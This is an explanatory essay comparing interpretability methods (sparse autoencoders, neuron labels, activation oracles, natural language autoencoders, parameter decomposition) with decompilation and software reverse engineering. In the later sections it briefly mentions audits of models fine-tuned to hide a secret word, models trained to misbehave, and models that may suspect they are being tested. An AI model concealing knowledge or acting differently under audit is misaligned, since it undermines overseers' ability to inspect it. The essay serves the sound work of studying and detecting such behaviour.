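In the small example, a better method than reading features one at a time could recover the strengths exactly as long as no more than two features were active. If features 1 and 2 both read 0.5, only one pair of strengths fits, namely 1 and 1. But the method would need to know the three directions, and researchers who record a network's activations see only the stored numbers. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to learn the directions from many such recordings. In its classic form, a sparse autoencoder computes:

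```
f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + c)
x' = W_dec f + b
loss = |x − x'|² + λ (f1 + f2 + ... + fn)
```

Here x is a recorded activation vector, and f is a list of n strengths, usually several times longer than x. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, one direction of length 1 for each strength, and x' is the vector the autoencoder rebuilds from them. The constants b and c are also learned. The first part of the loss measures how far x' is from x. The second part adds λ for every unit of strength, which favours explanations that use few directions.

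This penalty helps training find the right directions. When feature 2 is active alone in the example, a dictionary that contains its direction can describe the activation with a total strength of 1. A dictionary with only horizontal and vertical directions needs strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, which total 1.37 and so are penalized more.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The model's own neurons were much harder to interpret. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the paper's rubric, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did.

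### Faults in the dictionaries

The loss itself causes some problems. Suppose one feature is active at strength 1 and the dictionary contains exactly the right direction. If f is the estimated strength, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f is 1 − λ/2. Even a perfect dictionary would therefore understate the feature's strength.

Real dictionaries also miss much of what is in the activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when a model had to continue from a residual stream vector rebuilt by one of the best autoencoders of the time, it usually predicted text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda agreed that this seemed true, but said that converting performance into computing power is difficult because researchers rarely know the right scaling curve for a model. The estimate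 is also for older autoencoders. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several autoencoders, which may lose even more information. Researchers often add an "error term" for whatever the dictionary missed, but nobody can interpret that term.

Another fault is that features split. If a researcher trains a larger dictionary, one entry may turn into several narrower ones, so the number of apparent variables depends partly on the size the researcher chose. A related fault, absorption, leaves gaps in general features. The word "short" always starts with an s, so an autoencoder could describe it with two entries, one for "short" and one for "starts with s". If their directions are at right angles and both have strength 1, the total strength is 2. A single entry pointing between them needs a strength of only 1.41. Training penalises total strength, so it favours the combined entry,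 and the entry for "starts with s" then fails to respond to "short".

Dictionaries also vary between training runs. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. A decompiler that drew different variable boundaries on each run could still be useful, but nobody would treat those boundaries as facts about the program.

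Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers need to ask whether their data support only one explanation, a property statisticians call identifiability. Sparse autoencoders, among other methods, can seem to explain even untrained networks, possibly because the input text already contains overlapping features that a random network largely preserves. If so, the features an autoencoder finds may partly describe the text rather than the network.

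### Were neurons a better unit all along?

In 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two kinds of unit on a grammar test in which Llama 3.1 8B reads an incomplete sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should prefer "have" to "has" as the next word. They looked for the smallest number of units of each kind that could account for that preference.

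They ranked the units by their estimated influence on 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the ranking on 40 new pairs. In one test, they kept the top-ranked units and fixed all the others at their average values. A faithfulness score of 1 meant that the top-ranked units alone produced the model's full preference for the correct verb. They also fixed the top-ranked units instead, to see whether the preference disappeared.

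About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect scores on both measures, matching the autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues achieved this by estimating influence more accurately and by measuring neurons just before the layer's last matrix multiplication, which mixes the neurons together. Earlier studies had measured them after it. Measuring before it instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The same information was therefore much easier to divide up in the privileged basis than out of it, which fits Olah's argument about bytes.

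The comparison favoured the autoencoders, because their circuits could include the uninterpretable error term. But the grammar test uses simple sentence templates, and the neurons in a small circuit may not have clear meanings. Arora and colleagues also have some evidence that individual neurons can be meaningful. In questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they weakened or strengthened a single neuron that seemed to favour naming a capital. In most of their 50 questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

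Cammarata's essay also disputes the evidence that led researchers to superposition. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both. In another famous example, a circuit seemed to spread a car feature over several unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Olah in 2019, now says that no later neuron recovers it.

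He also retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger model had separate neurons for many kinds of car, but these neurons didn't combine unrelated things. This is direct evidence against superposition in that model, though image recognition may need fewer unrelated concepts than language does.

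His figures for language models depend more on judgement. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 7% of cases have two related jobs, in addition to the 90% with one main job. The result varies with how many weak activations he counts. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, but also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. When he counted only strong activations in small samples, he found that about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think a single score matters much, and included one partly because early readers wanted a rough number.

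*Media Monitor* also describes two sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' internal workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, since a reverse engineer could label nine-tenths of a program's variables and still have little idea how the program works.

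### How many neurons does a model need at once?

In a companion paper, Tigges and colleagues tested the neuron view more exactly on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, and the rest stay idle. The experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in each layer. When they kept only the 320 strongest activations, about 8%, prediction error rose by the 2.9% already mentioned. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

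inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended this test to 23 open models. For each, the post measured how many neurons had to stay on for every token to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
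| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. According to the post, Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token. With that expert counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

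These numbers weaken the idea that sparsity makes a large model easy to follow, because nobody can keep track of 286,000 variables for each word. They don't show that any neuron has a mixed meaning, since a bigger program may use more variables. The post's findings about experts are more damaging to the claim about neurons themselves. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

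### One neuron, several uses

Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles. They trace which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, rather than judging it only by the texts that activate it, and then group similar cases into "modes". Most neurons have a single mode, or one that matters far more than the others. When a compiler has reused a memory location, reverse engineers similarly follow each value to its uses to decide whether it is a counter or a price.

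*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, also looks at what neurons contribute. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes "John" more likely as the next word. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture, and an automatic description based on them did not mention John. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

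Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, take a middle position. They think most neurons do mix several concepts, but that researchers can separate these by studying the neuron's weights. Their method compares a neuron's weight vector w with every token in the model's vocabulary, which gives one score z per token. If a few tokens stand out sharply from the rest, the scores have high kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the outliers in a set of numbers are. The method looks for a nearby vector v that makes the tokens stand out more, by minimising:

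loss = −λ log(1 + kurtosis of z) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The second part, one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, stops v from moving too far from w. The method then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, up to 50 times. Each vector it finds is a "vocabulary channel", a proposed part of the neuron with its own meaning.

To test the channels, a language model wrote 40 texts that matched each channel's description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more strongly. The test covered 100 neurons in each of four layers, with two layers from each of two models. Depending on the layer, 46 to 71% of channels passed, compared with 34 to 49% at best for features from sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders were at a disadvantage because they were trained on the residual stream, not on neuron weights. Many channels failed, but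 an important advantage over autoencoders is that the method finds the same channels from different random starting points.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Much of the evidence for vocabulary channels concerns what activates a neuron, while Shone and Dunlap counted what it contributes. A neuron can respond to several things and still have one effect, as the John neuron does.

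The vocabulary method also resembles a decompiler in finding its units without running the model. A reverse engineer knows that four bytes form a variable because an instruction loads them together, and this holds for untried inputs too. By contrast, most evidence about neurons comes from activations on sampled text, and Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. testingthewaters stresses that interpretability should help people anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary text may have another role on unusual text, where unexpected behaviour is most likely.

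### What would count as a variable?

If the defenders of neurons are right, a network has variables in nearly the ordinary sense. The architecture fixes their locations, some serve more than one purpose, and researchers can study them without training a second model. This would confirm the weakest row of Olah's table, but it would not make every piece of knowledge easy to locate. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, even if those neurons mostly represent related concepts.

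The residual stream would still be a problem, because it has no privileged basis and every layer depends on it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition there but not among neurons. She argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, which is probably not worth correcting. She also notes that a method for splitting weights into parts, from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found fewer active parts in the neuron layers than there were neurons. On her view, a transformer is like a program whose parts have tidy local variables but communicate through a crowded shared memory. But Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This is the closest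 result so far to finding fixed addresses in that memory.

If superposition is common among neurons too, networks still have variables, but researchers can only estimate them. In every claim about a feature, they must then allow for interference from other features and for whatever the dictionary missed. This puts them in a weaker position than a reverse engineer, though it may be good enough for many purposes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons with trained tools on practical tasks. Neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, but they steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

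There may also be no single correct list of a network's variables. One sign of this is that dictionaries change with the random seed. Another is that in Cammarata's image models, a neuron for cars became many neurons for kinds of car as the model grew. Olah once suggested defining features as the things that would ideally each have their own neuron if the network had enough neurons. If larger networks keep making finer distinctions, that list may never be complete. Cammarata doesn't consider this a problem, because he cares about why things share a neuron, not how finely someone divides them. Still, a programmer can settle where a variable ends by checking which bytes an instruction loads, whereas the size of a feature may depend on how much detail the researcher needs.

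## How much do names help, and can machine-written labels be trusted?

In the earlier example of an unknown record, the number that the code compared with 18 looked like a person's age, but the binary would look the same if 18 were the number of holes on a golf course or the smallest order a shop accepts. In 1993 Ted Biggerstaff, Bharat Mitbander and Dallas Webster used the term "concept assignment problem" for the task of matching human concepts to pieces of code. They argued that a tool can recognise programming concepts, such as searching or sorting, largely from the form of the code. A concept such as reserving an airline seat depends on knowledge of the world outside the program, so readers have to infer it from informal clues, and names are among the best of these.

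### What names do for programmers

In 2006 Dawn Lawrie and colleagues asked more than 100 programmers to describe twelve functions whose variables were named with full words, abbreviations or single letters. Full words led to the best descriptions, though abbreviations often did about as well. In 2017 Johannes Hofmeister, Janet Siegmund and Daniel Holt had 72 professional developers look for defects in short pieces of code. The developers worked about 19% faster with full words than with letters or abbreviations.

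Eran Avidan and Dror Feitelson concluded that a misleading name can be worse than a meaningless one. They gave nine professionals six functions from real software, with either the original names or single letters in their place. For three of the six functions, the original names made no significant difference, partly because some of them were misleading. The sample was small, but the conclusion makes sense, because a reader who sees a variable called `x` at least knows that she has to study the code.

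There is also rarely one right name. In 2021 Feitelson and colleagues asked 334 people to name things in programming scenarios. The median probability that two of them would choose the same name was 6.9%, but most developers usually understood a name that someone else had chosen.

### Guessing the names that a compiler removed

Programmers write repetitive code, so the code around a variable often suggests what its author called it. Jaffe, Lacomis and colleagues, in *Meaningful Variable Names for Decompiled Code*, treated the problem as translation from one language to another. For each line f of decompiler output, their tool looks for the line e, with natural names, that makes this product largest:

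p(f | e) × p(e)

Here p(e) is the probability that a programmer would write e, and p(f | e) is the probability that compiling and decompiling e would produce f. The team estimated both from a large collection of C code. In one function, the decompiler had labelled four variables a1 to a4, which the programmer had called ctxt, error, msg and val. The tool suggested ctx, error, msg and val. It also suggested "status" for a fifth variable, which had no original name because the decompiler had added it. Overall, the tool recovered the original name 12.7% of the time and an approximation 16.2% of the time.

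Later tools replaced these statistics with neural networks. DIRE also uses the structure of the decompiled code, and DIRTY predicts types as well as names. VarBERT learns first from 5.2 million human-written functions and then from decompiled code. In *Len or index or count, anything but v1*, Pal, Bajaj and colleagues compared the three on the same data, counting a prediction as correct only if it matched the original name exactly.

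| Tool | Functions not seen in training | Programs not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| VarBERT | 50.70% | 37.17% |
| DIRTY | 38.00% | 32.65% |
| DIRTY, without placeholder names | 18.55% | 13.15% |
| DIRE | 35.94% | not reported |

The table shows how much measured accuracy depends on the test. DIRTY's own evaluation reported 66.4% accuracy, but this fell to 36.9% for functions absent from its training data. The evaluation also gave credit for repeating the decompiler's placeholder names, such as v2, which don't help a reader understand the code. Removing those cases halves DIRTY's score in the table.

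Exact matching is also too strict because it counts "enable" as a mistake for "enabled" and "buf" as a mistake for "buffer". Two developers seldom choose the same name, so a tool that matches the original half the time does surprisingly well, probably because so many variables in C have stock names such as len. But a reverse engineer needs to know whether the predicted names help.

### Two studies of readers

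Pal and colleagues gave 27 students 13 decompiled functions and asked them to pick the right description of each from four choices. The students were right 66.67% of the time with VarBERT's predicted names and 55.49% of the time with placeholders. They were also slightly faster with the predicted names. However, the team chose only functions for which VarBERT had predicted at least 75% of the names correctly, so the study mainly confirms that correct names help.

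*A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) tested a more realistic mixture of good and bad predictions. Forty people with reverse engineering experience, 30 of them students, answered questions about four functions. For each function, they saw either ordinary decompiler output or the same output with names and types predicted by DIRTY. DIRTY made no significant difference to how often they were right or how long they took, but they strongly preferred its names. The usual measures of similarity to the original names did not predict whether the annotations would help.

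One question shows how a correct name on the wrong argument can mislead readers. A function took three arguments: a tree, a function to call at each point in the tree, and extra information. DIRTY correctly predicted that there was a tree and a function, but it attached the function's name to the extra information. Almost everyone who saw placeholders matched the arguments correctly, while nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's names got them wrong. The people who got it right despite the names had looked at a line in the body that calls the function passed in. One of them reported ignoring the types and looking at how the code used each argument. Those who got it wrong mostly said they had relied on the names.

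This is one question about one function, and DIRTY seemed to help with some of the others. But across the study, people who answered incorrectly rated DIRTY's types as more helpful than people who answered correctly did. *Decompiling the Synergy*, a study of reverse engineers who work with language models, similarly recommends using the models as a quick first filter and relying on them lightly, because interpreting their results still takes expertise.

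### Labels for neurons

A variable in a binary usually had a name once, but a neuron or feature never did, and it may not match any concept people have a word for. Researchers therefore can't score its label against an original and have to test what the label implies about the network.

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Their method had three steps:

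1. GPT-4 reads texts that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation marked on each token, and writes a short label.
2. A language model reads only the label and some other texts, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The label's score is high if these predictions rise and fall with the real activations.

They labelled 307,200 neurons, of which a little over 1,000 received a score of 0.8 or more.

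A bad label can still get a high score. Cammarata's Titanic neuron, which also responds weakly to other voyages, suggests how this can happen. Suppose a simplified version of the neuron responds at 10 to the Titanic and at 3 to all other ships, and its label is "the Titanic".

| Text | Activation | Prediction from the label |
|---|---|---|
| The Titanic struck an iceberg | 10 | 10 |
| Survivors of the Titanic | 10 | 10 |
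| The ferry left at noon | 3 | 0 |
| A cargo ship in port | 3 | 0 |
| They boarded the liner | 3 | 0 |
| Bake the bread for an hour | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.96, although the label is wrong about every weak activation. Suppose a million words of ordinary text contain 20 that activate the neuron at 10 and 1,000 that activate it at 3. The label then covers only 2% of the words that activate the neuron, and the correlation over the whole text drops to 0.43. "Ships, especially the Titanic" would have been a much better label, but a model that sees only the strongest examples has no evidence for it.

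Neurons have most of their influence when they are strongly active, so the error matters less for explaining typical behaviour. It still matters for finding out everything a neuron can respond to.

Another test is to change the neuron and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the label implies. Jing Huang and colleagues did this with the GPT-2 XL labels later in 2023. Even the highest-scoring labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts named in the labels.

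Labels have since improved. Avrahamy and colleagues split a neuron's weights into "vocabulary channels", described each channel, and combined the descriptions into one label. In direct comparisons, these labels won two to three times as often as labels based on strongly activating texts. Removing a single channel from a neuron's weights also selectively weakened the neuron's response to the texts matching that channel. However, a random baseline passed the team's main test 17 to 25% of the time, so a label that passes is not necessarily right.

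### Sentences instead of labels

A label describes one unit across many inputs. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to describe everything in a single activation vector. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about activations. The researcher inserts the vector into the model's input where a word would go and asks, for example, whether a text is positive. In one test, other models had been fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The trained model found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool.

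It is hard to know where such an answer comes from, because an activation contains enough information about the input text for a model to partly reconstruct the text and answer from that. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. Llama 3.1 answered 64% correctly whether it read another copy's activations through a trained method or read only the text. Ministral answered 68% correctly from the text and 61% from the activations. When a fact was stored only in the model reading the activations, and not in the target model, the reading model often used that fact to answer. Such a reader can therefore describe knowledge that the target model lacks, much as Jaffe's tool named a variable that no programmer had created.

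The secret-word test avoids part of this problem, because the word was not in the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still treats reconstructed text as a general obstacle to evaluating these models.

### How natural language autoencoders work

Natural language autoencoders don't need a question. One model, the verbalizer, writes a description z of an activation h, and a second, the reconstructor, produces a vector from z. Training reduces the squared distance between that vector and h. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the accuracy of the reconstruction as the share of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average activation and 1 for a perfect one.

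This goal doesn't require z to be readable, so the team first trained both copies on text summaries written by Claude, which brought the share to about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The team also tested a description by editing it. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already chosen its rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the activation. About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that part of the description was correct, though the descriptions for the same poem also mentioned earlier lines that did not exist.

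In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

### How often the descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often contained false claims about the input text, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. The descriptions were more reliable on general themes than on details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

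More training doesn't remove these errors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that this is because reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, and a false description can do that, just as directions can lead someone to the right house even if they give the wrong colour for its door.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the gap on one publicly released model. The test used the reconstructor to choose which of two descriptions better fitted an activation. It chose the verbalizer's description over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed to something absent from the conversation, it chose the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage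 points, that is hardly distinguishable from guessing. The test assumed that the original descriptions were true, but some probably weren't, which would have pushed the result towards 50%.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from another released model. The reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of them. The test can miss real dependence, so the true share is probably higher. But simple classifiers recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the general topic, so the verbalizer may be adding details that the activations never contained.

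In small synthetic experiments, Dingeto also found that the two copies developed private codes, which were false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. The larger models show little sign of this. When Denamganaï had an unrelated model rewrite the descriptions, the change barely affected the reconstruction.

Researchers can directly penalise a verbalizer for false claims, but Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that this can make its descriptions less informative. One of their test texts announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary verbalizer placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. A verbalizer penalised for false claims throughout training described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which was correct but much vaguer. Penalising false claims only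 in a short final phase of training worked better, making the descriptions more accurate with little loss of detail. But the judge could check only claims about the text and how it might continue, so claims about the model's inner state, which auditors most want to rely on, were neither rewarded nor penalised.

The same study has some of the best evidence that descriptions are useful despite their errors. Qwen3-8B, a small model, was usually better at guessing an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. The descriptions revealed information that was in the activations but that the model couldn't output when asked.

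### Does the danger of misleading names carry over?

There is good evidence that machine-written labels and descriptions contain plausible errors, and that the scores researchers most often use can miss them. Similar errors have misled experienced readers of decompiled code.

A false label may leave an interpretability researcher worse off than no label, but this is still a conjecture. Testing it would take an experiment like the one with DIRTY, in which some researchers see wrong labels and others see only numbers. In the closest result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find out why a model had been trained to misbehave. Agents that could read activation descriptions found the underlying cause more often, even without access to the model's training data. The descriptions didn't help when the agents could search only the early training data that contained the key documents,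 where a direct search usually worked. So error-prone descriptions can help a reader overall. But no agents were given deliberately wrong descriptions, and people may trust descriptions more or less readily than these agents do.

The danger may be greater in networks. The people who overcame DIRTY's mistake did so by reading the line that called the function. A researcher can check a false claim about the input text just as easily, but if a description implies that a model suspects it is being tested, there is no line in the weights that would confirm or refute it. On the other hand, a researcher can read descriptions of many neighbouring activations and discount whatever appears only once, whereas a variable has only one name. This protects against random errors, but not against errors the verbalizer makes every time.

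## Does a network have modules?

A large program is too long to read, even with a correct name for every variable. Programmers therefore divide programs into modules, parts that a reader can understand while ignoring most of the rest. If trained networks have modules too, researchers can study a model piece by piece. Otherwise, the explanation of any one behaviour might depend on almost anything else in the network.

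### What a module lets a reader ignore

In 1972 David Parnas compared two designs for a small indexing program. The program reads lines of text, makes a version of each line starting at each of its words, and prints the versions in alphabetical order. One design had a module for each step, and all the modules worked directly on the lines in memory. A programmer who changed how the program stored lines had to change every module. In the other design, a single module stored the lines and the rest of the program could reach them only by calling its functions, so a programmer could change the storage by changing only that module. Parnas concluded that each module should hide a design decision that might change, which he called information hiding. Information hiding also helps people reading the code, who need to know what the storage functions return but not how they work.

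Herbert Simon had described a related property ten years earlier. He called a system nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact strongly and the parts interact only weakly with one another. In one of his examples, a building has well-insulated rooms, so the air in each room soon reaches an even temperature, while differences between rooms take much longer to fade. Someone studying one room can ignore the others over an hour, but over a day needs to account for their average temperatures and nothing else about them.

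Legacy systems often lose this property. A programmer in a hurry bypasses a module's functions and uses its data directly, others copy the shortcut, and eventually programmers can't safely ignore any part of the system. A redesign can restore the property. Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin studied Mozilla, the web browser whose code Netscape released in 1998. On average, a change to one file could directly or indirectly affect about 17% of the files. After a redesign later that year, the figure was below 3%.

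### Finding modules in a dependency graph

When nobody has documented a system's modules, a tool can try to recover them. It draws a graph with a node for each file or function and an edge wherever one depends on another, then looks for groups with many edges inside them and few between them. Bunch, which Spiros Mancoridis, Brian Mitchell and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, starts from a random grouping and moves files between groups for as long as its score improves. Bunch has its own score, but a simpler one is the modularity measure of Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan:

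Q = sum over all groups of [L/m − (D/2m)²]

Here m is the number of edges in the graph, L is the number of edges inside the group, and D is the number of edge ends attached to the group's members. The squared term is roughly the share of edges that would fall inside the group by chance.

Suppose a program has six functions. The functions read, split and check are all connected to one another, and so are sort, format and print. A seventh edge joins check to sort.

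| Grouping | Q |
|---|---|
| All six together | 0 |
| read, split / check, sort, format, print | 0.12 |
| read, split, check / sort, format, print | 0.36 |

In the best grouping, each group has three internal edges and seven edge ends, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18.

Modules are harder to recover in real systems. In 2013 Joshua Garcia, Igor Ivkovic and Nenad Medvidovic tested six recovery techniques on open-source systems, using eight architectures that experts had verified. Two techniques usually did better than the others, but even the best was surprisingly inaccurate. One likely reason is that counting edges doesn't measure information hiding. Parnas's storage module hides its decision well, but almost all the other modules call it, so a clustering tool may not separate it from them. Bunch can set aside such "omnipresent" modules before it groups the rest.

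### Clustering a network's neurons

A transformer's architecture does poorly by Parnas's standard because every layer reads from and adds to the same residual stream, much as every module in his first design worked on the same lines in memory. Training could still produce groups of neurons that interact mostly with one another, in a transformer or in a simpler network.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for such groups in image classifiers. They treated each neuron as a node and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of an edge. They then searched for the grouping with the lowest normalised cut, or n-cut:

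n-cut = sum over all groups of (edge strength leaving the group / edge strength attached to the group)

Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connections that lead outside it. For the six functions above, this share is one in seven, or 14%.

Some grouping will always look better than the rest, even in a random graph. So the team also shuffled the weights within each layer, which kept their sizes but destroyed their arrangement, and clustered the shuffled copies. One set of ten networks, each with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, learned to recognise handwritten digits. Training included dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, and then pruning, which removed 90% of the weights. When the team divided the neurons into ten groups, all ten networks had a lower n-cut than every one of 320 shuffled copies. Several large image models also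 had a lower n-cut than 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. Results for medium-sized networks were mixed.

The difference was real but small. In the digit networks, about 67% of a group's connections led outside it, compared with 74% in the shuffled copies. Simon would probably not have called these networks nearly decomposable, because someone studying one group alone would miss most of what affects it.

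The method also considers only the strength of connections, not what the neurons do. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) instead groups neurons by how similar they are, but cautions that modularity in graph theory differs in important ways from what engineers mean by the word. *Neural Sculpting* (2023) found that the modularity score often could not distinguish different structures and was zero for densely connected networks regardless of the number of groups. Most language models are densely connected.

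### Dividing the weights instead

Clustering puts each neuron in exactly one group, but a network's working parts may share neurons, and even share weights. Take a layer with two inputs, two outputs and these four weights:

```
[3  1]       [1  1]     [ 1  -1]
[1  3]  = 2 ·[1  1]  +  [-1   1]
```

The matrix is the sum of two parts, one that responds to the sum of the inputs and another that responds to their difference. The computer multiplies by all four weights, but when both inputs are 1, their difference is zero, so the second part can be removed without changing the output. Grouping the weights or neurons can't reveal this, because every weight contributes to both parts.

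A matrix can be split in endless ways, so researchers need a rule for choosing one. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), attribution-based parameter decomposition looks for parts that add up to the original weights, are as simple as possible, and are needed on as few inputs as possible. Each part was as large as the whole network, so the method took a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses less memory by splitting each matrix into rank-one matrices, the simplest kind of piece, like the two above. It tests whether pieces are unnecessary by removing random combinations of them. The paper's experiments used toy models.

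The latest version, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also searches for the most damaging combination. This matters because two pieces can cancel each other out. Removing both then leaves the output unchanged, so a careless test would call both unnecessary, although removing either one alone would change the result. In words, the method minimises a weighted sum of five quantities:

- the change in output after removing the worst combination of supposedly unneeded pieces
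- the change after removing a random combination
- the number of pieces needed for each token
- an extra penalty for pieces that many tokens need
- the size of whatever the pieces leave out of the original weights

The team applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The result used about 10,000 pieces, with an average of 205, or about 2%, needed for each token. When the team allowed between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use hardly changed. Features, by contrast, keep splitting as their dictionary grows, so the stable number is good evidence that the pieces reflect something in the network.

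The decomposition is still far from exact. With only the needed pieces, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8 to 12% of its original training. A 20-step search for harmful combinations of "unneeded" pieces left the output somewhat recognisable, but a 160-step search destroyed it.

The pieces also span components that engineers designed as separate. In one layer, a pair of pieces made several attention heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the pair's contribution affected all of those heads. An attention head is therefore not necessarily a module, even though it looks like one in an architecture diagram.

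Parnas judged a module by whether a change could stay inside it, and the team ran a similar test. They edited one piece of the model by hand so that the model completed emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked but had some side effects elsewhere. Light retraining on 947 examples also worked, with fewer side effects. Retraining on ten examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but other text more. The team had deliberately picked an easy case, so the experiment shows only that local edits are sometimes possible.

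These pieces are closer to single statements than to modules. The method includes a step for combining them into larger components, but the team rarely used it. One of the method's developers said in a discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that it would have trouble separating circuits that are active on every token. Omnipresent functions cause similar trouble for software tools, but a programmer can at least see where each function begins and ends.

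### Training a network to have modules

Another approach is to train networks to be modular. Filan and colleagues added a penalty for poor clustering to the training of a small digit classifier. The penalty did not reduce accuracy before pruning. In the pruned network, it lowered the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51 but also lowered accuracy on new images from 93.4% to 89.6%. Starting training from weights that already formed groups did not reduce accuracy, but it worked much less well in convolutional networks, the usual design for image models at the time.

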